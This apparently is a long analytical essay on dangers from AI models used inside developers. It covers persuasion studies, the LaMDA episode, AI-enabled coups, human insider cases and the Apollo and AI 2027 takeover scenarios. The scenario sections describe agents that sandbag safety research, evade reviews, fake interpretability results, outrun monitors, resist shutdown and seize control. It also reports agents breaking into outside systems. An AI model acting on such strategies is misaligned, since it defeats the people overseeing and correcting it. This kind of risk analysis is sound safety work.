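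A proper test would have to involve a choice that participants would regret once they understood it, such as revealing a password or signing away a legal right. Researchers could not easily run such a test ethically. The donation experiment comes closest, since donating means giving up money, but participants could lose at most £1, and many people are glad to support a children's charity.

The results still fit poorly with the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the forecasting half of it by arguing that forecasting is unlike chess, where heavy computation can give AI a decisive advantage in speed. Persuasion by text looks more like chess in this respect, because the AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly as a person. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people can use AI tools too, and they expect advances in AI to improve human abilities. An employee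 unsure about an agent's argument could ask a different model to look for flaws in it.

They also have some evidence from outside the laboratory, noting in 2025 that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections and that this had not materialised. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point about their own results that a persuader has to reach its audience and hold its attention. It is hard to get people to have a 14-minute conversation without paying them. An AI developer's staff are an exception, since their job requires them to read what the models write.

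### From paid strangers to staff

Hackenburg and colleagues tested members of the public, who were strangers to their persuaders. Any conclusion about people who build AI systems and work with them daily is therefore an inference, and the available evidence is mixed.

Staff know more than the public about how models fail, and knowledge seems to help people resist AI persuasion a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 among those who knew less. Staff also know that they are talking to a machine, but this may help less than one would hope. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite did not find that labelling a message as AI-generated made it less persuasive.

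Familiarity with a model might make staff easier for it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. In an AI company, the trusted persuader could be a colleague who advises caution, but it could also be the model, since an engineer may have had thousands of useful exchanges with it. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen AI's persuasive effect, which is probably the most important thing to find out about staff.

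The experiments also measured only how well models persuade when instructed to. A misaligned agent would have to try it without instructions and without alarming whoever reads the records. Agents have occasionally made such attempts. In AISI's tests, one pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Persuasion leaves a written record that a monitor can read, but a reasonable-sounding case for skipping a slow review would look much like the honest advice engineers give one another.

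### The engineer who believed LaMDA

In 2022, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine sided with LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had not released. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, his group was testing chatbots based on LaMDA for hate speech and other toxic behaviour, and this work convinced him that the model had a sense of personhood. He transcribed nine conversations and submitted an argument that LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. In one exchange, included in a document that Google's top executives received, the chatbot wrote that being turned off would be like death.

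Lemoine then took LaMDA's case outside the company. He told *Wired* that LaMDA had asked him to get it a lawyer (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Lemoine invited a lawyer to his house to talk to the chatbot, which by his account "chose to retain his services". He also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings. Google denied this. The lawyer later backed off because, Lemoine said, the lawyer feared losing his licence. According to Fortune (2022), Lemoine also spoke to members of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical activities.

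Google put its engineer Blake Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 and dismissed him in July. CNN (2022) reported that Google had extensively reviewed his claims that its LaMDA system was sentient and called them "wholly unfounded". Google said it dismissed him for violating its employment and data security policies. Almost all AI researchers agreed that LaMDA was not sentient.

While LaMDA was confined to Google, its words reached a lawyer, Congress and the national press through one man whose job was to look for its faults. Nobody has shown that LaMDA had any aim of its own, and this could happen without one. Two former leaders of Google's work on AI ethics, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, said they had warned the company that people could come to believe such technology was sentient. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots on the public, including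 "AI psychosis", had surprised most observers.

The case is also evidence that the checks worked. Other people could read the transcripts and judge the claim, and there is no sign that LaMDA gained any access or resources. But Lemoine's claim was extraordinary and he made it as publicly as he could. If a model convinced an engineer that a safety test was a waste of time, the engineer would probably just quietly stop running it. One case also can't show how often staff form such beliefs, since the beliefs they keep to themselves go unreported.

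### Advice that nobody has to argue for

An agent that advises people may be able to influence their decisions without having to change anyone's mind. When a manager asks for a summary of test results, or a recommendation on which monitoring system to buy, the manager often has no firm view yet and can't see what the agent has left out. In an AI company, some of this advice is about the company's own models, such as how much access to give them and whether they are ready for release. A researcher who works with an agent every day can look at the underlying data, but an executive who reads a one-page summary of that researcher's report is further from the evidence, and an agent may have drafted both documents.

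Senior people do use AI in this way. In an interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described his new way of working: "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". The quotation appears in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. This is one executive's remark, and it does not show that a model has changed any of his decisions.

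No study has measured how far an AI system's advice changes decisions inside an AI developer. The persuasion experiments provide a little indirect evidence, because participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader had its facts wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Employees have more time to check and more at stake than participants paid £12 an hour through a survey site, but they may not check a summary against the original, since people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original.

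A company can check advice by comparing it with what happened afterwards, and an adviser that was often wrong would lose influence. This check works well for frequent decisions with quick results, such as which software bug to fix first, but badly for one-time decisions, such as whether to give a new model access to the company's research cluster, because the company has no series of results to judge the adviser by.

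An internal model's advice can also reach people outside the company. Stix and colleagues suggest that AI companies might come to advise governments using "oracular" internal systems, and so gradually displace democratic institutions as the place where societies make decisions. They give no example, and governments would have to defer to a company to a remarkable degree for this to happen. On a smaller scale, it is easier to imagine a company's staff briefing officials with analysis from a model that nobody outside the company can examine. Withholding the model from general release would not prevent this, although it did remove the government pathway for Mythos Preview.

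### Leaders with a model of their own

The danger could come from the people who control the model as well as from the model itself, and an obedient system would be more useful to them than a misaligned one.

Anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, which Stix and colleagues cite, that AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. The danger would be greatest if a few leaders had exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's. Those systems might also have hidden loyalties, meaning that someone had trained them to secretly serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

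The experiments on poisoned training data make hidden loyalties somewhat more plausible, although a loyalty that held across many situations would be much harder to plant than the gibberish in those experiments. An executive would have advantages over an agent in planting one, because an executive can choose who works on the training data and direct reviewers away from it.

Stix and colleagues write that once such a group had the systems, it could use AI that follows illegal orders, break into automated military equipment, develop weapons in secret, or paralyse the people who would normally organise resistance. All of these go far beyond anything an AI developer has disclosed. The first two also assume that armed forces already rely on AI or automated weapons.

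Apollo's report includes this in a broader account of how power could build up inside a company without outsiders noticing. It treats loss of control, in which the AI system itself is the threat, as a separate scenario. If models improved their successors mainly through better software, outsiders would not see the new data centres and large purchases of equipment that usually reveal a big advance. The company could then have a workforce of AI copies that never stopped working. Regulators would be unable to keep up, and labour movements would have little influence over a company that hardly needed human workers.

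In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. The group may begin with no bad intentions and slowly start using the model for its own ends, such as finding the psychological weaknesses of people who stand in its way. Ordinary corporate wrongdoing usually requires subordinates and leaves a paper trail, but this kind might do neither. Power could also shift without any plot if a government came to depend on one company's systems for its most important work.

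Hackenburg and colleagues describe a milder possibility involving a released model. A company that supplied persuasive AI to both sides of a political contest could tilt the result by choosing which positions its models would argue for. The company's leaders could do this without conspirators, though they would need customers, and outsiders could at least test the model for bias.

All of this would be misuse, so even a convincing case for it would not show that misaligned agents are dangerous. But it does count against the broader claim that a model does no serious harm until its developer releases it, because the leaders in Apollo's example never release theirs. Misuse could also hide misalignment. Leaders who wanted to keep their use of a model secret would have to exempt it from monitoring and keep most of the staff away from its records, so nobody would be in a good position to notice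 if the model had aims of its own.

### Who could still refuse

A company's leaders would have to overcome the power of boards, rivals, employees, courts and governments. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about external limits applies to these leaders as much as to a misaligned agent. A chief executive with a highly capable private model still needs electricity, processors and a bank account, and a court can freeze the account. The armed forces would have to give software control of their weapons before anyone could turn that software against the state, so governments can be careful about granting that control.

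Rivals make exclusive access hard to keep. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic's private Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead, which is not long enough to overpower a government. That would change if one company's models began to speed up its research much more than its competitors' did. Stix and colleagues consider this plausible, and if it happened in secret, the rivals might not know how far behind they were.

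Leaders still need their employees. Anthropic's agents spent most of their session time waiting for human input, so a leader who dismissed the engineers would leave many agents idle. Employees can also talk to outsiders, as unnamed OpenAI staff did about the German wiki. Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA, but his case shows how quickly one determined employee can bring a private system to Congress's attention.

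A board can remove a chief executive, but only if its members know what is happening and are willing to act. A body with the authority to ask questions may not use it, as with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the August risk report. To make such oversight routine, Stix and colleagues at Apollo recommend that companies set rules for who may use a powerful internal model and for what purpose, create a dedicated board to supervise internal use, and share information about these models with selected government agencies. They also reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that many define deployment broadly enough to include a company's own use. Some of these texts were only proposals, and a court might read the others more narrowly.

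Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup or a serious attempt at one, so the argument rests on reasoning about what future systems could do and on how people have seized power in the past. Outsiders can already measure how much of a developer's work still passes through people who could refuse to do it. That share matters more than the number of agents, because a leader can more easily ignore a regulator who knows nothing than an engineer whose approval the system requires.

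## What human insiders have done with privileged access

The employees a company relies on to refuse a bad order are also well placed to do damage on their own. Many jobs come with access that could ruin a business or kill people, and a few people in them have abused it. An AI agent working inside an AI developer is in a similar position, because it is already past the barriers that keep outsiders out.

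Official inquiries have examined some human insiders in great detail. Five well-documented cases come from biological defence, aviation, banking, intelligence and free software. These cases are famous because they went badly, so they are useful evidence of how insiders do harm but almost no evidence of how often people with similar access do so.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax at the US Army's infectious disease institute since 1980. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against him.

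Ivins was in charge of a flask of spores that investigators identified as the parent of the material in the letters. The institute restricted entry to his laboratory and recorded when staff came and went. From January to July 2001, Ivins spent less than nine hours there outside normal working hours. In September alone he spent more than 31, and he later could not explain why. The institute had less control over the spores. Investigators found 14 withdrawals from the flask that were missing from Ivins's log.

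The investigation lasted seven years, and Ivins, a leading anthrax expert, helped with its early stages. Investigators needed new genetic tests to trace the spores, which they compared with 1,070 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Only eight matched, and all eight came from Ivins's flask. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

No court has therefore tested the evidence, and there are reasons for doubt. The genetic tests point to a flask that other people also had access to, although investigators say they ruled them all out. The FBI had earlier investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the genetic evidence later cleared. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the tests and discussed how hard it was to quantify the link between the letters and the flask. If the FBI was right about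 the flask but wrong about Ivins, the sender was probably still an insider or someone who got the anthrax from one.

### Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, deliberately crashed the aircraft into a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising over France. According to the French air accident investigator BEA (2016), Lubitz changed the altitude set on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet less than half a minute after the door closed behind the captain. The aircraft hit the mountain about ten minutes later.

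The investigators concluded that Lubitz had crashed the plane deliberately and had practised the settings on the previous flight while alone in the cockpit. Air traffic controllers called him repeatedly and got no answer. People in the cabin knocked on the cockpit door and then struck it violently, but they could not get in because the door had been reinforced to keep out hijackers.

The safeguard against an unfit pilot had failed earlier. Lubitz had a history of depression, and a relapse would have invalidated his medical certificate, but the system relied on him to report it. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* says a doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Nobody told the airline or the aviation authorities. Instructors and examiners had rated Lubitz's flying above standard, and the pilots who flew with him had reported no concerns.

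### A trader's hidden positions

Jérôme Kerviel was a trader at the French bank Société Générale, where his desk was allowed a net market risk of up to €125 million. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspectors concluded that he began taking unauthorised positions in 2005 and hid them with fictitious trades. By January 18, 2008, he had bet €49 billion on a rise in share indices, about 390 times his desk's limit. *Mission Green* puts the loss from closing this position at €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits he had hidden the year before.

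Many people checked Kerviel's work. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* describes an earlier bank inquiry that found 93 alerts staff had not properly followed up. Most staff followed their procedures but accepted his explanations too readily, some of which he supported with forged emails. His desk had no direct manager for more than two months in early 2007, just as he began to build his largest positions. A routine calculation of how much capital the bank needed to hold finally exposed him.

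The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had stolen money, but his hidden trades increased his official results and therefore the bonus he could expect. They also found signs that a trading assistant had helped him, but left that question to the courts. The bank had an interest in blaming one employee rather than its management. A French government inquiry was more critical of the bank. Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* says the inquiry found that the bank had received a warning about its security and controls the previous year.

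### Files from the NSA

Edward Snowden was a contractor who maintained computer systems in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying service. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says he began mass downloads in July 2012 and left for Hong Kong in May 2013 with about 1.5 million classified documents.

None of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. His job involved moving large numbers of files, so his copying did not set off the NSA's alerts for unusual traffic. When another administrator asked why he was using so much storage, he gave an explanation that fit his duties. He also persuaded several colleagues to share their security credentials. His employer reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, 2013, the same day the first newspaper article based on his documents appeared.

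The harm is disputed. The committee says the US government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars to limit the damage and would eventually spend billions. It did not interview Snowden or the people who had worked with him, and its report argues the case against him. His supporters regard him as a whistleblower who exposed surveillance the public had a right to know about. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1% of the documents. Snowden says he has not shared the full collection with anyone, but the committee doubts this.

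### The XZ Utils backdoor

The person or group behind the XZ Utils backdoor started with no special access. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful improvements. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, pressed the program's overworked maintainer to share control, and by 2023 Jia Tan had become a maintainer too.

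In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that could have let its author into a great many servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it in March because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. The altered versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux, and nobody has reported any damage. The author's identity is still unknown.

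### Where people died

In these cases, people died when an insider's job gave them direct control of something lethal. Insiders with access to money, files or code caused other kinds of loss, or had to take further steps that gave someone else a chance to intervene.

| Insider | What the role controlled | What still had to happen before anyone died | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivins, if the FBI is right | Live anthrax and laboratory equipment | Preparing and posting the spores | 5 dead, 17 ill |
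| Lubitz | An airliner in flight | Nothing, once he was alone in the cockpit | 150 dead, including Lubitz |
| Kerviel | Trades in the bank's name | No obvious route to a death | €4.9 billion lost |
| Snowden | Secret files | Someone hostile using the information | Secrets published, cost disputed |
| "Jia Tan" | Code that many servers would run | Wider installation, a break-in and an attack on something fragile | No known damage |

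Five cases chosen for their differences cannot establish a rule, and exceptions are easy to find. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the Soviet Union the names of people secretly working for the United States, and the Soviet authorities executed several of them. Ames had access only to information, but the Soviet government was ready to act on it. Information can therefore be nearly as dangerous as a weapon when someone with the means to kill wants it.

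Access that could be used to kill does not usually lead to deaths either. Pilots fly passengers safely every day, and many researchers had worked with the strain of anthrax used in the letters without killing anyone. Direct control makes it easier for the rare person who intends harm to cause it, but it doesn't create that intention.

The pattern also concerns deaths, but the California statute counts other harms as serious too. The crash passes the statute's threshold of 50 casualties, but the anthrax letters, with 22 victims, do not. Kerviel's losses were several times the financial threshold of $1 billion, although a lawyer might dispute whether a failed bet counts as loss of property. An insider with access only to money can therefore do damage on that scale without physically hurting anyone. None of the five cases came close to the stricter standard in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling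 Policy. The XZ backdoor might have come closest if Freund had not noticed the delay.

### What physical access adds

The anthrax case gives sceptics a good argument, because having no hands would have been a serious obstacle for an AI agent. According to the FBI, Ivins had to grow and dry the spores in a specialised laboratory and drive about three hours to a postbox. An agent would need laboratory robots or a human helper for each of those steps. An AI developer also has no obvious reason to keep pathogens or airliners, so its agents start with much less access to lethal objects than Ivins or Lubitz had.

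Flight 9525 is less reassuring because Lubitz crashed the plane by entering a number into a computer, and the autopilot stayed on until the end. He needed to be in the cockpit mainly to keep the captain from coming back and changing the setting. If an agent sent the same command from elsewhere, the captain could switch off the autopilot.

Some dangerous equipment can also be controlled from a distance. In 2000, Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio and a computer to make the system release raw sewage into local parks and rivers. No one died, but a similar attack on a chemical plant or a hospital could be much worse. An agent inside an AI developer would first have to get access to such a system. Agents have entered outside systems using credentials they had found but not been given, although none of the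 systems disclosed so far controlled anything lethal.

### How an agent differs from a human insider

Speed makes agents more dangerous. At Société Générale, a risk team raised an alert on January 7, 2008, about the trades that eventually exposed Kerviel. Staff took 12 days of emails and meetings to establish that the trades were fictitious, and he kept adding to his position for most of that time. Snowden's downloads lasted about ten months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread from one machine to several clusters in less than 13 hours. Checks designed to catch an employee within a few weeks would be of little use against agents this fast.

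Agents can also find accomplices more easily than human insiders can. According to the FBI, Ivins acted alone. Lubitz waited until he was alone, and Kerviel may have had one helper. A human insider who tries to recruit a colleague risks being reported, which is one reason large conspiracies are difficult. An agent's colleague may be a copy of itself with the same inclinations. None of the hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face told a human.

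An AI agent acting on its own aims lacks the outside help that some human insiders have had. Snowden had journalists to publish his documents, lawyers in Hong Kong, a WikiLeaks activist who accompanied him to Moscow and a government that granted him asylum. The XZ backdoor may have been the work of a team. To get similar help, an agent would have to contact people who might report it. The lack of help lowers the risk, though perhaps not by much for an attack that requires only software.

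A developer can keep far more complete records of an AI agent than an employer can of a person, often including the agent's written reasoning. Germanwings could not read Lubitz's thoughts, and the doctors who knew something about them did not pass it on. A developer can also replay an agent's decisions, which is impossible with a person's. But records help only if someone reads them in time. Every employer in these cases had useful records, yet Ivins's unusual hours came to light from the institute's entry logs only after people had died, and Société Générale's staff explained away one alert after another. People at Anthropic see only a tiny fraction of the records of its agents.

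The effect of punishment is harder to judge. Fear of prison or disgrace presumably stops many people from abusing their access, but it did not stop these five, and it does not deter somebody who expects to die. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. Its developer can shut it down or retrain it, but this would deter only an agent that cared about its own future, and such an agent would also have a reason to hide its behaviour.

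Fear of punishment can also stop people from admitting that something is wrong. Lubitz had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training and had little insurance against losing his licence. BEA thinks fear of losing the right to fly, and the financial consequences, may have contributed to his silence. It recommended support groups for pilots and ways to reduce the financial harm of losing a licence. A developer can make it much easier for an agent to report a problem, for example by giving it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, as Anthropic did when it replayed one of its break-ins. This lowers the risk from agents that are stuck, but probably not from agents that are trying to cause harm.

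Human insiders' clearest advantage over AI agents today is long-term planning. Kerviel concealed unauthorised trades for more than two years, and whoever planted the XZ backdoor worked towards it for about as long. An agent's session often ends within hours or days, and Anthropic's most capable internal models have recently been only a month or two apart. A two-year plan would have to survive many changes of model, and each new model might have different aims. However, agents can leave notes for later agents, as OpenAI's agents did for weeks in the company's package store. A developer that gives its agents longer tasks and lasting memory would remove part of the protection that short sessions and frequent replacement provide.

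### What a good record is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to extend trust to AI systems in stages, as they already do with people. Ivins had two decades of experience with anthrax by 2001, and Lubitz had passed every flying test. Snowden held a security clearance and had passed a routine reinvestigation in 2011, although the investigators had not spoken to his former CIA supervisors, who had repeatedly reprimanded him. These records were better evidence of each man's competence than of how he would use his access.

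The XZ case is the most worrying of these for staged trust, because Jia Tan's good work may have been a deliberate way to get control of the program. If so, better work would only have earned trust sooner. A misaligned agent could do the same if it could stick to a plan for long enough. It might also earn access without any plan, by being useful, and go wrong later when its circumstances changed. Lubitz's case looks more like this, since his symptoms returned about five months after his last medical certificate.

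A good record may still be useful evidence despite these failures, because a test that screens out most unsuitable people can miss a few, and we rarely hear about the people it screens out. But a developer should be wary of removing the checks on an agent's large jobs because it has done small ones well. Société Générale's inspectors blamed the losses partly on a manager who trusted his traders' answers without examining their positions.

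### Why the human rate does not carry over

Nobody knows what proportion of employees do serious harm, which is the first difficulty with estimating the danger from agents by multiplying that proportion by the number of agents. BEA found that information about earlier cases like flight 9525 was limited and hard to obtain, even though airlines are among the most closely regulated businesses in the world. Any count also leaves out insiders who haven't been caught, and Jia Tan would have gone undetected for longer if Freund had been less curious.

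It is also unclear what to count as one agent. Counting each of the roughly 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's main platform as one employee gives 30,000 employees. But if that many agents ran day and night for a year, they would work about 263 million hours, as much as roughly 146,000 people working 1,800 hours each. Counting by hours would therefore make the estimate nearly five times as high, with no change in the agents' behaviour. Counting each session as a new agent would give a third answer.

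Even with an agreed unit, the human rate depends on human motives and constraints. The FBI attributed Ivins's actions to mental illness and fear for his vaccine research, and the inspectors who investigated Kerviel pointed to his bonus. Agents do not have these motives, but they may have tendencies that people lack, such as a habit of persistence that their training rewarded. The threat of prison and the difficulty of finding accomplices also affect the human rate, and neither applies to agents in the same way.

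Multiplying also leaves out the correlation between copies of one model. A company can expect a few bad employees among a thousand and plan for them, but copies of a model may all fail together, so the average number of failures is a poor basis for planning.

Access also varies among employees and among agents. An average misuse rate for all employees would combine airline pilots with receptionists, and one for all agents would combine those that can change a monitoring system with those that can only read a document. A developer could learn more by measuring how often its own agents misuse a particular kind of access in a particular kind of work. Anthropic's search of its hacking tests produced such a rate, but that rate may not apply to other tasks or to the next model.

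## Two written scenarios that begin inside a laboratory

No disclosed case shows an AI agent following a long-term plan against its developer, so people who worry about this have written scenarios of how it might happen. Two of the most detailed date from April 2025. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Apollo Research, sketches a scenario in a few pages, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a much longer story month by month. In both, the trouble begins with a model that a company uses for its own research.

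A scenario can show which steps a catastrophe would need and who would have to permit them, but it cannot show that the events are likely. Readers can then ask whether those people would do so. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, which can mislead readers. If seven independent steps each had an 80% chance of happening, all seven would happen only about 21% of the time. The writers can answer that other routes lead to the same outcome, and Kokotajlo's team says it explored many.

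### A system told to improve AI research

An Apollo report by Stix and colleagues imagines a company that gives a highly capable AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to about a third. Its developers are impressed, so they give it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who want to change its goal. It concludes that it needs more power, that it may get around human rules, and that it must stop anyone from altering its goal. Each time it evades a rule and gets more done, its success reinforces the evasion. In the most extreme version, it comes to seek power for its own sake. The report also covers executives who use a private model to gain power.

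OpenAI's training reinforced a similar habit by rewarding an agent for breaking in to copy a program it was supposed to recreate. However, the agents that later attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test.

Apollo's report sorts an internal system's possible permissions into reading (data, code and details of the company's oversight), writing (such as the code that trains its successor) and executing (merging code, using tools or directing people). It does not match these permissions to the steps of the scenario, but most matches are easy to infer.

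| Step | Affordance | Human decision | Public release needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes training much cheaper | Research code and computing power | Use it for AI research | No |
| It manages large parts of the research | More computing power and authority over research | Reward its success with more autonomy | No |
| It evades reviews and hides this | Permission to change training or monitoring code | Leave it with that permission | No |
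| It makes hidden copies and shapes its successors | Administrator rights, some of them stolen, and access to training | Keep using it, unaware of what it has done | No |
| It secretly gains control of the company | Its place in most of the company's work | None described | No |
| It attacks critical infrastructure | A network connection and a very large number of copies | None described | No, though copies at partner companies would help |

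Attacks on outsiders come last in this scenario, but they could come much earlier. Stix and colleagues expect a research system to need internet access to read new papers. With that access, the system could cause harm outside the company as soon as it was willing and skilled enough to do so. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without first gaining control of their developer.

The harm becomes catastrophic at the last step, when the system attacks infrastructure that people need to stay alive. The earlier steps make the system harder to stop. By the time it attacks, millions of copies might be working throughout the company and its partners, and the developers might be unable to regain control even after discovering what had happened.

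The step before it is the weakest, because Stix and colleagues do not explain how the system would gain control of the company. Doing most of a company's work is different from controlling it, and a system that ran every computer might still need a director's signature or a bank's consent. Stix and colleagues also write little about the people defending power grids and hospitals, although Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such defences to limit the damage from any attacker.

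In this scenario, faster progress gives people less time to check each new system. Apollo's report illustrates the speedup with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a company needs to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency normally triples every year and AI raises the yearly factor to nine, efficiency triples every six months, so the company makes a year's ordinary progress in half the time.

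This is a doubling of the rate of progress, not a tripling as the report describes it, because two ordinary years would also multiply efficiency by nine. Tripling the rate would multiply efficiency by 27 in a year, and an ordinary year's progress would take four months.

### OpenBrain and its agents

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for such events, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They warn that their guesses about 2027 and beyond are much less grounded than those about 2025 and 2026.

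The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, which is catastrophic, OpenBrain builds a series of agents that each help create the next. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear but does not plot against them, while Agent-4 does. Agent-4's training mainly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and reliably rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. As a result, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it cares almost nothing about what humans want.

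| Step | Affordance | Human decision | Public release needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027: Agent-2 helps to build Agent-3 | Training data, code and data centres | Keep Agent-2 private and use it for AI research | No |
| June: Agent-3 does most of the research and starts advising on strategy | About 250,000 copies and the trust of company leaders | Rely on it more as its short-term advice proves good | No |
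| September: Agent-4 spoils some safety research | Authority over research and the company's cybersecurity | Give it both jobs | No |
| October: Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 | The same | Vote 6–4 to continue internal use | No |
| November: Agent-5 arranges reassuring evidence and wins more autonomy | Company data, a hand in designing the monitoring, and influence over leaders | Let it work on power plants, lobbying and defence | No |
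| December: Agent-5 advises senior officials | Direct conversations with them | Give officials access | No, but people outside the company now use it |
| 2028: Agent-5 directs the building of factories and weapons | Military systems, factories and robots | Remove people from military decisions and waive regulations | No, although OpenBrain releases it that year |
| 2029 to 2030: its successor takes over and kills almost everyone | A worldwide robot economy | Accept the successor and let it expand | The authors do not make it a condition |

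OpenBrain releases a smaller and cheaper version of Agent-3 in July 2027, but the plot doesn't depend on it. An unreleased model has already affected the outside world by then, because Chinese spies stole Agent-2's weights in February, without any involvement from Agent-2 itself.

A misaligned agent could probably first harm outsiders in September, when Agent-4 is running OpenBrain's cybersecurity. It monitors the company's network and constantly attacks it to find weaknesses, so it has the skill and opportunity to break out, but it chooses to stay. In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that somebody would eventually notice an escape, while staying lets Agent-4 earn more trust and design its successor. They acknowledge that they might be wrong, since a system that doubted it could control its successor might prefer to leave. Agents outside the company could also act without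 waiting for approval.

The agents in the 2026 incidents were far less patient than Agent-4, so we can learn little from them about its strategy. A company could see nothing wrong whether its model was safe or waiting to act.

In the story, however, OpenBrain's staff do find something wrong. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing it badly. Tools that inspect its internal activity suggest it is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. The evidence is circumstantial, and some executives argue that pausing would give the lead to a Chinese rival only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes to continue, though two members changing their votes would have reversed the decision.

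In the other ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Both endings begin with the same model and the same access, so whether catastrophe follows depends heavily on how people respond to a warning. But Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4.

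AI 2027 explains in its notes why monitoring might fail. If OpenBrain spent 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needed a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4 for the same amount of work, it could check about a tenth of Agent-4's work. Agent-4 could also do much of its forbidden research openly, because making Agent-5 obey Agent-4 requires almost the same research as making it obey OpenBrain. Later in the scenario, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for inspecting its own internals. The tool gives the right answer in every test, then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

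### When OpenBrain loses control

By November, OpenBrain has authorised Agent-5 to act in the outside world. It can help the armed forces develop weapons and attack Chinese computer systems, and it can lobby the government for the company. A month later, it is talking directly to powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders, most of whom use it for hours a day.

Whether this counts as a danger from an undeployed model depends on which of the two senses of "deployed" is used. California's law would count giving Agent-5 to officials as deployment, because they are third parties. But the public does not get Agent-5 until the middle of 2028, when the model's influence over the government is already secure. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external only, so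 in May 2027 the British government still does not know about Agent-3. Britain gets limited access to some copies in August, but only because the White House wants its allies' goodwill.

In 2030, Agent-5's successor kills people by releasing biological weapons in major cities. But the authors describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future, because officials would soon depend on Agent-5 for advice about everything, including whether to trust it.

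A later date is also defensible. In December, Agent-5 can mislead people but can't yet defeat them by force, and it avoids an open coup because they could probably still shut it down. They lose this option during 2028, when American generals overcome their discomfort and take humans out of military decisions. Agent-5 has told the generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI systems are making the same argument in Beijing.

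According to *AI 2027*, the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because its users already want to believe it. This assumption about persuasion is modest, since AI has already beaten champion debaters in one kind of conversation. The scenario's bolder assumption is that officials would let one system advise nearly all of them.

### Whether self-improvement overcomes outside limits

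The two sides disagree most directly about what happens when AI systems start improving themselves. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers this a crux and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had written so little about it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot overcome "external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems" by improving its own design. They also think the field is nowhere close to such self-improvement, but their main argument would apply even if it were.

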